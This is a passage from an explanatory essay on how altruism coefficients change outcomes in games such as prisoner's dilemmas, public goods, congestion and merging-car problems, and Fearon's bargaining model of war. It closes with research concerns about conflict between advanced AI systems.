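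This is easier to see with the mixing form of altruism, which reduces the weight on one's own payoff. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) uses that form and obtains thresholds of (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S). The denominators are the same, so comparing the thresholds only requires comparing T − R with P − S.

The thresholds also describe how an agent between them treats partners whose coefficients differ from its own, provided that each agent knows the other's. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent with α = 0.5 is a "conditional defector". It cooperates with a self-interested agent, which always defects, and receives nothing. It defects against an agent with α = 1, which always cooperates, and receives 5. It cares about both partners equally but treats the generous one worse, because defecting against a cooperator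 lowers the total payoff by less than defecting against a defector.

In the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, an agent with the same coefficient is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with altruists and defects against egoists. An observer might think it was rewarding kindness and punishing selfishness, although its utility contains no such motive.

All these thresholds assume that a unit of payoff counts the same however much the recipient already has. Xu and colleagues instead have agents weigh the logarithms of payoffs, so a unit counts more when the recipient has little. The threshold when the other agent cooperates becomes log(T/R) / log(R/S).

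Logarithms require positive payoffs, so we add 1 to each payoff of the assistants' game, which gives 5, 4, 2 and 1. With ordinary payoffs, both thresholds are still 1/3. With logarithms, the threshold against a cooperator falls to 0.16, because defecting would cut the other agent's payoff from 4 to 1, a large loss on a logarithmic scale. The threshold against a defector rises to 0.76, because an agent that cooperates alone is itself left with 1. The concern for fairness that logarithms introduce therefore makes mutual cooperation easier to sustain, but it also makes an agent less willing to start cooperating while the other defects. Xu and colleagues consider only when mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, so their analysis doesn't cover this second effect.

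### Larger groups

With more than two agents, we have to decide what α multiplies. Take a public goods game with n agents. Each has some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot, and the organiser multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among them. We assume r is below n but above 1, so contributions raise the total.

An agent that contributes 1 unit gets r/n back and so loses 1 − r/n. Each of the other n − 1 agents gains r/n. If α applies to each other agent's payoff separately, contributing is worthwhile when α(n − 1)r/n is at least 1 − r/n, which gives

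α ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

If α applies to the average payoff of the others, the gain that counts is only αr/n, and the condition becomes

α ≥ (n − r) / r

With ten agents and a multiplier of 2, the first threshold is 0.44 and the second is 4. The two are equivalent, because a weight of 4 on the average reward of the nine other agents is a weight of 0.44 on each of them. A designer who writes "own reward plus the average reward of the others" may believe that she has built an impartial agent, but it gives each of the others only a ninth of the weight it gives itself, which is below the first threshold, so it will contribute nothing. With 100 agents and the same multiplier, the thresholds are 0.49 and 49.

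Unlike the prisoner's dilemmas, this game doesn't become Chicken or Stag Hunt at intermediate levels of altruism. It is linear, so the cost and benefit of a contribution don't depend on what the others contribute.

The same issue arises with reward sharing, in which each agent keeps part of its own reward and gives the rest away. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains their best choice whatever the others do. This share is called the self-interest level, and researchers have also measured it in learning agents. For two agents with the assistants' payoffs, it is 3/4. Each agent then keeps three quarters of its own reward and receives a quarter of the other's, which is equivalent to an α of 1/3.

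Willis and colleagues then add more agents to the game. A cooperator still gives up 1 and creates 3, but the other agents divide the 3 equally. If agents also divide what they give away equally, the self-interest level falls to 3/5 with three agents and 1/4 with ten. Agents keep less because they have more partners to share with, not because the dilemma is worse. The weight each agent puts on another's payoff, relative to its own, is 1/3 at every group size.

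When each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, agents can do better by sharing only with the one whose cooperation they depend on. Each can then keep 3/4 again, however many others there are.

Experiments suggest that people don't consistently care about either each person or the average. In *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), participants played a public goods game in groups of four or forty. Each player had 10 cents, and each cent contributed returned half a cent to every player. By our formulas, the threshold for caring about each other person falls from 1/3 to about 0.03 as the group grows, while the threshold for caring about the average stays at 1. More people contributed in the larger group, as expected if they cared about each person.

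But in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, cooperation fell as the group grew. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) attributes the difference to how the return from full cooperation changes with group size. In the public goods game, that return grows with the group. In this prisoner's dilemma it stays constant, so one person's cooperation benefits each of the others less in a larger group. Someone who cared about each person would need the same α in a large group as in a small one, while someone who cared about the average would need a higher α. The fall in cooperation therefore fits concern for the average better. People may also have expected others to behave differently in large groups, which these thresholds don't account for.

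### A measure for any game

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, extend the idea to games with any number of agents and choices. They add A times the total payoff of all agents to each agent's own payoff, and look for the smallest A at which some equilibrium has the highest possible total. They call this number the selfishness level. Because the total includes an agent's own payoff, the agent's weight on itself is 1 + A and its weight on each other agent is A, so our α equals A / (1 + A). A selfishness level of 1 corresponds to an α of 1/2, and an infinite level means no α below 1 is enough.

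The level is calculated from an outcome with the highest total. Each way that one agent could gain payoff by changing its choice gives a ratio, the agent's gain divided by the fall in the total. The largest ratio is the A that the outcome requires. If several outcomes share the highest total, the level is the smallest A that any of them requires. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a defector gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so A is 2 and α is 2/3, as before.

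The table shows the levels for some of the games that Apt and Schäfer analyse, with numbers filled in.

| Game | Selfishness level (A) | Corresponding α |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemma 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Prisoner's dilemma 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Public goods, 10 agents, multiplier 2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Traveller's dilemma, bonus 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
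| Traveller's dilemma, bonus 50 | 24.5 | 0.96 |
| Matching pennies, tragedy of the commons, price and quantity competition | Infinite | None below 1 |

The first and third games have the same selfishness level, but at α = 0.5 only one of them has a bad equilibrium. The selfishness level depends only on whether a good equilibrium exists, so it can make a dilemma look easier to resolve than it is.

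The traveller's dilemma shows this more clearly. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus a bonus, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus the same sum. Self-interested travellers undercut each other until both claim 2. With a bonus of 2, an α of one third is enough to make two claims of 100 an equilibrium. But if both claim 2, a traveller who raises her claim loses 2 and the other gains 2, so she has no reason to raise it when α is below 1.

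Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal but decided against it, because the level of altruism needed would often be infinite, even for easy games. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, since neither agent can improve the outcome alone, but sensible agents seem unlikely to stay there.

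Willis and colleagues think that the existence of one good equilibrium is too weak a test. Agents may not know which of several equilibria to aim for, and even if there is only one, an agent may defect if it suspects that another will. They therefore require cooperation to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. They also define social dilemmas so that cooperating always raises the total reward, which excludes the 4, 3, 2, 0 game and guarantees that enough reward sharing will pass their test. Their standard seems safer for agents from different developers that have no history together. Apt and Schäfer's may be enough when one operator can start all the agents off cooperating.

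A designer could also change the number of altruists instead of the strength of their altruism. Rothe describes work by Hoefer and Skopalik on games in which agents compete for shared resources, such as roads. Hoefer and Skopalik calculate how many complete altruists are needed for at least one equilibrium to be optimal, and how many are needed for every equilibrium to be optimal.

### Games that need a coefficient of 1

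Apt and Schäfer prove that a game with finitely many choices has a finite selfishness level exactly when at least one of its best outcomes is stable, meaning that no agent would raise its own payoff by moving to another outcome with the same total payoff. Every finite congestion game has a finite selfishness level, including games in which drivers choose between roads.

A finite level of altruism can still be very demanding. Suppose that two AI agents split the $6 cost of a server and one of them could rent a small machine for $1 instead. By leaving, it would save $2 and cost the other $3, so it stays only if α is at least 2/3. If the server cost $100, the agent would stay only if α were at least 0.98.

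The games with infinite levels have little in common. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they don't. The payoffs always sum to zero, so an altruistic player's utility is 1 − α times its own payoff, and any α below 1 leaves its choices unchanged. But there is no conflict that lowers the players' total payoff, as there is none in chess, so altruism has nothing to resolve. If players may choose at random, Apt and Schäfer's measure drops from infinity to 0.

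In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a share of a resource, and each unit is worth less the more the agents take in total. Two agents who take x₁ and x₂ receive x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) and x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂). Their total payoff is highest, at 0.25, when they take half the resource between them. Apt and Schäfer conclude that no amount of concern for the common welfare will make agents choose that outcome.

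Even partial altruism can recover most of the payoff lost through selfishness. With the additive utility, each agent takes 1/(3 + α) of the resource in the symmetric equilibrium where the resource survives. Two self-interested agents together take 0.67 and receive a total payoff of 0.222. At α = 0.5 they take 0.57 and receive 0.245, which recovers about 80% of the loss. Partially altruistic agents never quite reach the best outcome because, close to it, an agent that takes slightly more barely lowers the total payoff but noticeably raises its own.

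The same algebra applies to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. Two firms with α = 0.5 also recover about 80% of the profit they lose by competing, but their customers pay higher prices. Apt and Schäfer's calculation includes only the firms' profits, so its "social optimum" is the output of a cartel. By the definitions in the first section, altruism between these firms would produce collusion.

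In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices instead of quantities, and the firm with the lower price makes all the sales. When two firms charge the price that maximizes their joint profit, either can undercut the other by a tiny amount and take the whole market. It gains almost as much as its rival loses, so undercutting is attractive at any α below 1. The same is true at every lower price above cost, so two firms with α = 0.99 would end up selling at cost, just as selfish firms would.

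## Failures between agents who value each other's payoffs highly

The price-cutting firms of the previous section compete as hard at α = 0.99 as at 0. Other agents who care a great deal about one another can also reach a bad joint outcome, and sometimes their altruism contributes to it, because each agent holds back for the others' sake.

### Two cars that both give way

In an early study of this problem, Geary and colleagues simulated a car that has to leave its lane because a fire truck has stopped ahead. A second car is alongside it in the lane it needs to enter. The first car can merge ahead of the second or behind it, and the second can continue or yield. Whichever goes first gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0. If both try to go first they may collide, and if both hold back neither gets where it is going. As in Chicken, there are two equilibria, and each car prefers a different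 one.

Planning software for self-driving cars often treats such an encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower picks the best response. The game has a clear solution once the cars know who leads, but nobody assigns the roles on the road. Geary and colleagues therefore ran the merge with every combination of assumptions about who leads. The cars started up to one and a half car lengths apart, and each replanned every 0.4 seconds, expecting the other car to behave as predicted.

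| Who each car thinks is leading | What the cars do | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the second car is | First merges behind, second continues | 4.87 s |
| Both think the first car is | First merges ahead, second yields | 6.25 s |
| Each thinks it is | Both press on | 9.89 s |
| Each thinks the other is | Both give way | 10.0 s |

Any run that ended in a collision or a standstill was scored as 10 seconds, the time limit. So pairs of cars that both gave way failed every time, and pairs that both pressed on nearly always failed. Because both kinds of failure get the same score, the times can't be used to judge which is worse. They also don't measure the effect of altruism, because the runs differed only in which car each one assumed was leading.

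Geary and colleagues analyzed the effect of altruism separately. They used the mixing form, in which a car with coefficient α gives its own payoff a weight of 1 − α. A car prefers to go first if its α is below ½ and prefers the other to go first if its α is above ½. Two cars below ½ both press on, and two cars above ½ both give way, so the merge goes smoothly only if one is above and the other below. The "area of conflict" is the share of a square, with one car's coefficient plotted from 0 to 1 along each axis, in which the cars disagree about who should go first. Here it is 0.5.

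With the additive form, the area is 1 when the two cars have the same amount at stake. Each car prefers to go first at any α below 1, so altruism makes no difference. If going first is worth twice as much to the second car as to the first, the first gives way whenever its α is above ½, and the area falls to 0.5.

Additive altruists never both insist on giving way, because an agent would have to value the other's payoff above its own to do that. But at α = 1, where each agent values both payoffs equally, neither car has a preference about who goes first, and they may still both wait. If each picks at random, half the time they will both wait or both go.

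As a remedy, Geary and colleagues propose the nested version of the mixing form, in which each car takes the other's altruism into account. This reduces the area of conflict from 0.5 to 0.386. An earlier, shorter paper, *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020), did vary altruism in simulation. Across 25 pairs of coefficients, the cars came into conflict in 13 with the mixing form and 9 with the nested form, close to what the areas predict.

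The improvement is smaller than it looks because it depends on the cars being different. If both cars have the same coefficient α, the nested formula gives a car's own payoff a weight of 1/(1 + α) and the other's a weight of α/(1 + α). The first weight is larger at any α below 1, so neither car yields. The remedy eliminates mutual yielding, but two cars with a coefficient of 0.9 now get in each other's way just as two selfish cars do. A manufacturer that gave all its cars the same coefficient would gain nothing in an evenly matched merge. Geary and colleagues also find that the remedy has the smallest area of conflict only when the stakes are similar, with one car's stake between about a third and three times the other's.

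They also tested whether people drive this way by having 11 participants steer a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. When the participants drove "as if in a rush" and the autonomous car was also aggressive, the cars crashed. The set-up could not produce mutual yielding because the autonomous car reacted only when the participant was ahead of it.

In a second test, the researchers told participants that the other car was either more or less aggressive than they were, although its program never changed. Participants merged behind the car when they believed it was more aggressive and ahead of it when they believed it was less aggressive. Geary and colleagues take this as support for the nested form. But a selfish driver would also let a car through if she expected it to barge in, so the test does not show that participants cared about the other car's satisfaction.

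### Agents who want almost the same thing

The cars want opposite things, but agents who want nearly the same thing can do worse. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents who each provide one part of a service and choose the quality of that part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, q, plus a bonus ε if its part is the weaker one. If the parts are equally good, each agent gets half the bonus. We can think of the bonus as the effort an agent saves by doing slightly less than its partner.

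Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 7 in whole numbers and ε is 4. If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each. This is the only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up there if they consider only the learner's own reward. Apart from the range of choices, the game is the traveller's dilemma of the previous section with 2 added to every payoff.

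Conitzer and Oesterheld call the agents almost perfectly aligned with the people who use the service, because an agent's payoff never differs from q by more than 4. With more quality levels, this difference becomes as small as we like compared with the range of possible quality. But an agent's choice depends on what it gains from the next small step. From a tie, an agent that drops by 1 loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus, so it can have a reason to lower quality at every point even though its payoff stays close to q.

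Would it help if the agents also cared about each other? We extend the example, as our illustration, by giving each agent the additive utility. When they tie at quality q, each has a utility of

(1 + α)(q + ε/2)

If one agent undercuts the other by δ, its utility becomes

(q − δ + ε) + α(q − δ)

Comparing the two, undercutting pays when

δ < (1 − α)ε / (2(1 + α))

With ε = 4, the limits are as follows.

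| Altruism coefficient | Undercutting pays for any cut smaller than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

A coefficient of one third is enough to stop the undercutting if quality comes in whole numbers, but no coefficient below 1 is enough if quality can vary continuously. The two agents' bonuses always add up to ε, so whatever one gains in bonus the other loses. An agent with α = 0.99 gains very little utility from winning the bonus, but it can always find a cut in quality that loses it even less. Who gets the bonus stops mattering only at α = 1, where both agents have the utility 2q + ε.

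The size of the steps can therefore matter more than the agents' altruism. Conitzer's slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us* use a version in which quality runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and the bonus is 22. Undercutting from 100 to 90 raises an agent's payoff from 111 to 112. By our formula, an α of 0.05 is enough to prevent this. With steps of 1, the agents would need an α of 0.83, and with steps of 0.1 they would need 0.98. A developer could instead allow only steps of 20, and then even selfish agents would not undercut each other.

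Stopping the undercutting is not enough to raise agents who are already at the bottom, because neither gains by moving up alone, even at α = 1. The same is true in the traveller's dilemma.

### Altruism and the worst equilibrium

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in larger groups using congestion games, in which agents choose roads, network links or machines that get slower as more agents use them. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. The price of stability makes the same comparison for the best equilibrium. Both measures include only the costs that agents bear themselves, not their concern for other agents' costs.

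*The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) found that the price of anarchy can rise with altruism. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) restates that result and compares several other kinds of game. Its altruism coefficient is equivalent to our additive α. The table shows the worst possible ratio for each kind of game, according to the 2014 paper's formulas.

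| Kind of game | Formula | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses several resources, delays rise linearly | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| n agents split fixed costs (here n = 10) | n/(1 − α) | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Each agent uses one resource, delays rise linearly | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Very many tiny agents, delays rise linearly | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

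The second row has the simplest explanation. Suppose ten agents share a server that costs $18, although a $1 machine would serve all of them. Each pays $1.80. A selfish agent would leave and rent the small machine by itself for $1. An agent with α = 0.5 would also save 80 cents by leaving, but the other nine would have to pay $1.80 more between them. It values their loss at 90 cents, so it stays. All ten reason the same way and go on paying 18 times what they need to. At α = 1, an agent would stay however expensive the server was, because leaving alone always adds $1 to the group's total bill.

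The same ten agents would have no reason to leave the small machine, where each would pay 10 cents. This good equilibrium exists even among selfish agents, so the game has a selfishness level of 0, the best possible score, however bad its worst equilibrium is. Apt and Schäfer describe the selfishness level as unrelated to the price of anarchy.

For the first row, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example to which we can add numbers. Three drivers share three main roads and three side roads. A main road takes 3 minutes for each car on it, and a side road takes 2. Each driver can take a short route of one main road and one side road, or a long route of two main roads and one side road. If all three take their short routes, nobody shares a road and each trip takes 5 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every main road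 carries two cars and each trip takes 14 minutes.

Now suppose that all three drivers are on their long routes and one switches to her short route. She shares its main road with both of the others and its side road with one of them, so her trip falls from 14 minutes to 13. The changes on the main roads cancel out for each of the other two, but the one who shares the side road loses 2 minutes. At α = 0.5 the switch is not worth making. The ratio is 14/5 = 2.8, as in the table. Selfish drivers would never get stuck here, because on these roads the short route is quicker for each driver whatever the others do.

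Chen and colleagues explain that games between altruists have more stable outcomes, or equilibria, because each agent also counts the harm that changing its action would do to others. Some of the additional equilibria are bad, but others are good, so the best equilibrium tends to improve. For games in the first row, they prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. For ten agents who split fixed costs, their upper bound on the price of stability falls from 2.93 for selfish agents to 1.96 at α = 0.5.

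In the last two rows, altruism also improves the worst equilibrium. Suppose many drivers choose between a bypass that always takes 60 minutes and a short road whose travel time is proportional to the number of drivers on it, reaching 60 minutes if everyone uses it. Selfish drivers all take the short road and spend 60 minutes each. The average would be lowest, at 45 minutes, if half of them took the bypass. At α = 0.5, one third take the bypass and the average is about 47 minutes. Altruism helps here because a driver who moves to the bypass shortens the trip for everyone still on the short road and delays nobody.

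The rows differ most clearly at α = 1, where the agents are perfect altruists and stop when no single agent can lower the total cost by moving. In the games in the last two rows, some agent can always make such a move unless the total is already as low as possible. The three drivers and the ten agents with the server are stuck at a higher total, which they could lower only if several of them moved together.

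Chen and colleagues also study games in which agents cover sites or markets and lose value by duplicating one another. The price of anarchy in these games is 2 at every level of altruism. In their example, one agent can cover either of two sites, and a second can cover only the first site or nothing. If the first agent covers the first site and the second stays idle, neither can raise the total by moving alone, but they could double it if both moved.

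Even the games in the third row can have an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten identical machines at random. Their expected total delay is 19 instead of 10, because some machines get several agents and others get none. Chen and colleagues show that picking at random is an equilibrium at every level of altruism. The agents may all want to spread out, but an agent that cares about the others still doesn't know which machine is free.

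So far, all the agents in these examples have been equally altruistic. Self-driving cars, however, might be altruistic while human drivers remain selfish. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, examines this case in road networks formed by joining roads end to end or side by side, where some of the traffic is completely altruistic. In the worst case, congestion is higher than if all the traffic were selfish. This possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches none or all. It also grows as delays rise more steeply with traffic. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later investigated when altruists are guaranteed to reduce congestion in such networks.

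If real traffic resembles Brown's worst case, introducing altruistic cars could make congestion worse before making it better. But all these results describe the worst possible network, and real networks may be very different. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of whether altruism raises or lowers congestion in practice.

Chen and colleagues note that a toll equal to the delay a driver causes others gives her the same incentives as altruism, with α equal to the rate at which she trades money for time. Such a toll would also leave the three drivers stuck on their long routes.

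### Agreeing who goes first

Most of these agents need a way to coordinate more than they need further altruism. Geary and colleagues recognise this for their cars, and mention letting the cars negotiate who leads before they move instead of redesigning the rewards. A convention can also settle who leads, without messages. Geary and Gouk give the example of an intersection where cars enter in the order they arrived.

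An agreed priority works in the merging game even if the cars are selfish. If the rule is that the car already in the lane goes first, the merging car obeys because it would rather wait than crash. The rule also works for two cars that would each prefer to give way, because if one is going to wait, the other does better to go than to wait too. But both have to follow the same rule and read the situation the same way. In the experiment described in the first section, the two language models that pulled over to opposite sides for an ambulance each followed a sensible convention, but not the same one. Merging cars may also disagree on who arrived first, and Geary and colleagues assume that they have no direct way to ask.

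Communication solves the server problem just as easily. Once one agent proposes that all ten move to the $1 machine, and each believes that the others will, nobody has a reason to stay behind or leave afterwards. The three drivers can likewise agree to take their short routes, and a dispatcher can assign the ten machines.

The shared service is a harder case because two selfish agents can promise each other a quality of 7, but each would then gain by delivering 6. With whole-number steps and α above one third, neither would break the promise. Altruism makes the promise worth keeping, but the agents still rely on communication to reach the best of the eight ties that are now equilibria. With very fine steps, each agent would again gain by breaking the promise at any α below 1, so they need some way to enforce it.

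Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss several ways to sustain cooperation, including repetition, which kept the two assistants cooperating in the first section. But some games happen only once, and cooperation that depends on repetition can be brittle. In simulations by Moon and Conitzer, agents on a social network learned of betrayals only as the news spread from neighbour to neighbour. The group could suddenly go from full cooperation to none when conditions changed gradually.

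Agents can also commit in stages, as states do when they disarm. Conitzer illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. The first agent adds a line to its program that makes it cooperate with 40% probability, then waits for the second to add the same line. If the second agent refuses and defects, it gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. It does better by adding the line and continuing, since further rounds of commitment can bring both agents' payoffs close to 2. Each agent must be able to verify the other's commitment before taking the next step.

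If agents can read each other's programs, they may not need stages. When both use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither has a reason to switch, but the smallest difference between the two programs prevents cooperation. Oesterheld's more robust version cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The 1% ensures that two such programs, each simulating the other, eventually stop and cooperate. Both solutions rely on developers choosing the right program in advance, and Conitzer and Oesterheld would prefer a system that could learn to cooperate this way by itself.

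## Bargaining, fighting and spite

Talking helps agents that only need to coordinate, but agents that want different things also have to bargain, and some end up fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, since both sides lose something in a war that a settlement would have saved. In his model, even rulers who care only about their own states usually have good reason to make peace, which bears on the Mohists' claim that rulers go to war because they don't care about foreigners.

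### Why fighting is a puzzle

Fearon gives the example of two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. A fight is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share under a settlement, both prefer settling to fighting when

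p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range of settlements that both agents prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so it exists whenever fighting is costly. If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and each agent's cost is 0.1, A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will let A have any share below 0.7.

Fearon assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like, have no taste for gambling, and don't enjoy fighting for its own sake. He considers these assumptions mild. If he is right, self-interest alone can't explain war. He argues that scholars must also explain why two states that fought could not find terms that both preferred to fighting. Scholars often say only that each state expected to gain more than it lost.

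### What prevents a settlement

One obstacle is private information. If each person is sure of winning the $100, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, so those who disagree must know different things. They could avoid a fight by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

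In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

The parties may also agree on each side's odds of winning but not know how much the other wants to avoid a fight. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected such bluster, so the warning had little effect. A state can make a threat more credible by mobilising troops, but this works partly because it creates a real risk of war.

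The second obstacle is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. States face the same problem when striking first gives a large advantage.

A state that is growing stronger has a similar problem, because it can't promise not to use its future strength. Its declining rival may attack now, even if it expects no attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

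Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne. He finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* illustrates this with two countries that draw lots for a holy site. The loser has no reason to give up the site peacefully unless something binds it to the result.

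*War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. They can explain why a dispute might end in war, but whether a particular dispute does is closer to random.

Partiality still matters, because a party that valued both sides' payoffs equally would have no selfish reason to bluff and nothing to gain by breaking a deal to enlarge its own share. But the partiality that the Mohists blamed causes war only when one of Fearon's obstacles is also present.

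### Altruism in the bargaining model

To see how much altruism would help, we extend Fearon's model, as our illustration, by giving both parties the additive utility with the same α. A settlement is then worth x + α(1 − x) to A, and a fight is worth (p − c_A) + α(1 − p − c_B). Both parties prefer settling when x lies between

p − (c_A + αc_B)/(1 − α) and p + (c_B + αc_A)/(1 − α)

The width of this range is

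(1 + α)(c_A + c_B)/(1 − α)

The table uses the same numbers as before, p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each.

| Altruism coefficient | Shares for A that both accept | Width |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | Any share | 1 |

Altruism widens the bargaining range in two ways. Each party counts some of the other's costs as its own, and each cares less about who gets the prize because it values what the other receives. At α = 0.5, the range is three times as wide as it is between self-interested parties.

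Spite has the opposite effects. At α = −0.5 the range is a third of its original width. At α = −1 it shrinks to a single point, and below that no settlement exists that both agents prefer to fighting. A war between two such agents would not be a costly conflict in terms of their utilities, but the people they serve would still lose 0.2 of the prize.

If only one party is altruistic, the range widens only on that party's side. When A has α = 0.5 and B is self-interested, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. Peace is easier to reach, but A can end up with less than the 0.5 it would have insisted on if it were self-interested.

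### Where altruists still fight

A wider range makes it easier to settle when both sides are too confident. Suppose the two people with the $100 are each certain of winning but have α = 0.5. Each values a fight at $70 ($80 minus half of the other's $20 loss) and an even split at $75 ($50 plus half of the other's $50), so they can settle even though each still expects to win a fight.

If A doesn't know how costly a fight would be for B, some risk remains. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight over. A's cost is 0.1 and p is still 0.6, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4. The table shows the demand that maximises A's expected utility.

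| Altruism coefficient of both | Share A demands | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 58% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

An altruistic A demands more than a selfish one because it knows that an altruistic B will give up more before fighting, and it would still rather have the prize than let B have it. At α = 0.8, A demands everything and B always gives in, so they never fight and A gets the whole prize.

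B would also still like to bluff. In Fearon's model, A learns nothing from B's announcements if B loses nothing by making them, because B would say whatever led to the smallest demand. The same is true at any α below 1, since B still prefers a larger share for itself.

Altruism can also overcome a first-strike advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. Self-interested parties can't make a stable settlement, because A would attack if its share were below 0.7 and B would attack if A's share were above 0.5. At α = 0.5, both would keep to any settlement that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. A stable settlement requires an α of at least one third. But at any α below 1, both will still attack if each is sure that the other is about to, like the two fearful rulers in an earlier section.

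Avoiding a preventive war can require more altruism. Suppose A and B dispute a resource that yields 1 unit a year, and 1 unit a year forever is worth 10 units today. A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 this year and 0.8 from next year on, and a war costs each side 1 unit. If both are self-interested, B expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from attacking now. If B waits, A can offer it all of this year's yield, but from next year A will demand 0.9 of the yield every year. Waiting would be worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks.

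B also attacks at α = 0.5. At that value, B would rather surrender the whole resource next year than fight over it, and A, which values its own payoff twice as highly as B's, would take advantage of that. B's willingness to give way later gives it another reason to fight now, until α rises above two thirds and B prefers peace.

If A and B can't divide the prize in our original example, B will let A have all of it rather than fight if B's α is at least 0.6. A is more likely to win a fight, so its α must be at least about 0.71 before it will do the same for B. At these levels, each would also abide by a lottery it had lost.

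### When advanced AI systems would fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent AI from causing vast suffering, argues that private information and commitment problems could lead to catastrophic conflict even between AI systems that are each aligned with their own principals.

Clifton, who works at the Center, describes two ways very intelligent systems could avoid such waste. They could let each other inspect copies of themselves, which would reveal their goals and commitments. They could also replace themselves with a jointly designed successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

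He gives several reasons why they might fail anyway. A system whose rivals are gaining strength might not have time to build a more transparent successor. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another properly. And a very complex system's willingness to fight might be impossible to summarise, so that others could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation.

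Clifton also adds miscoordination to Fearon's list. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to make peace if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. Clifton is more worried about what agents do before they talk, when one may commit itself to rejecting any settlement below a certain share without knowing what the other has committed to.

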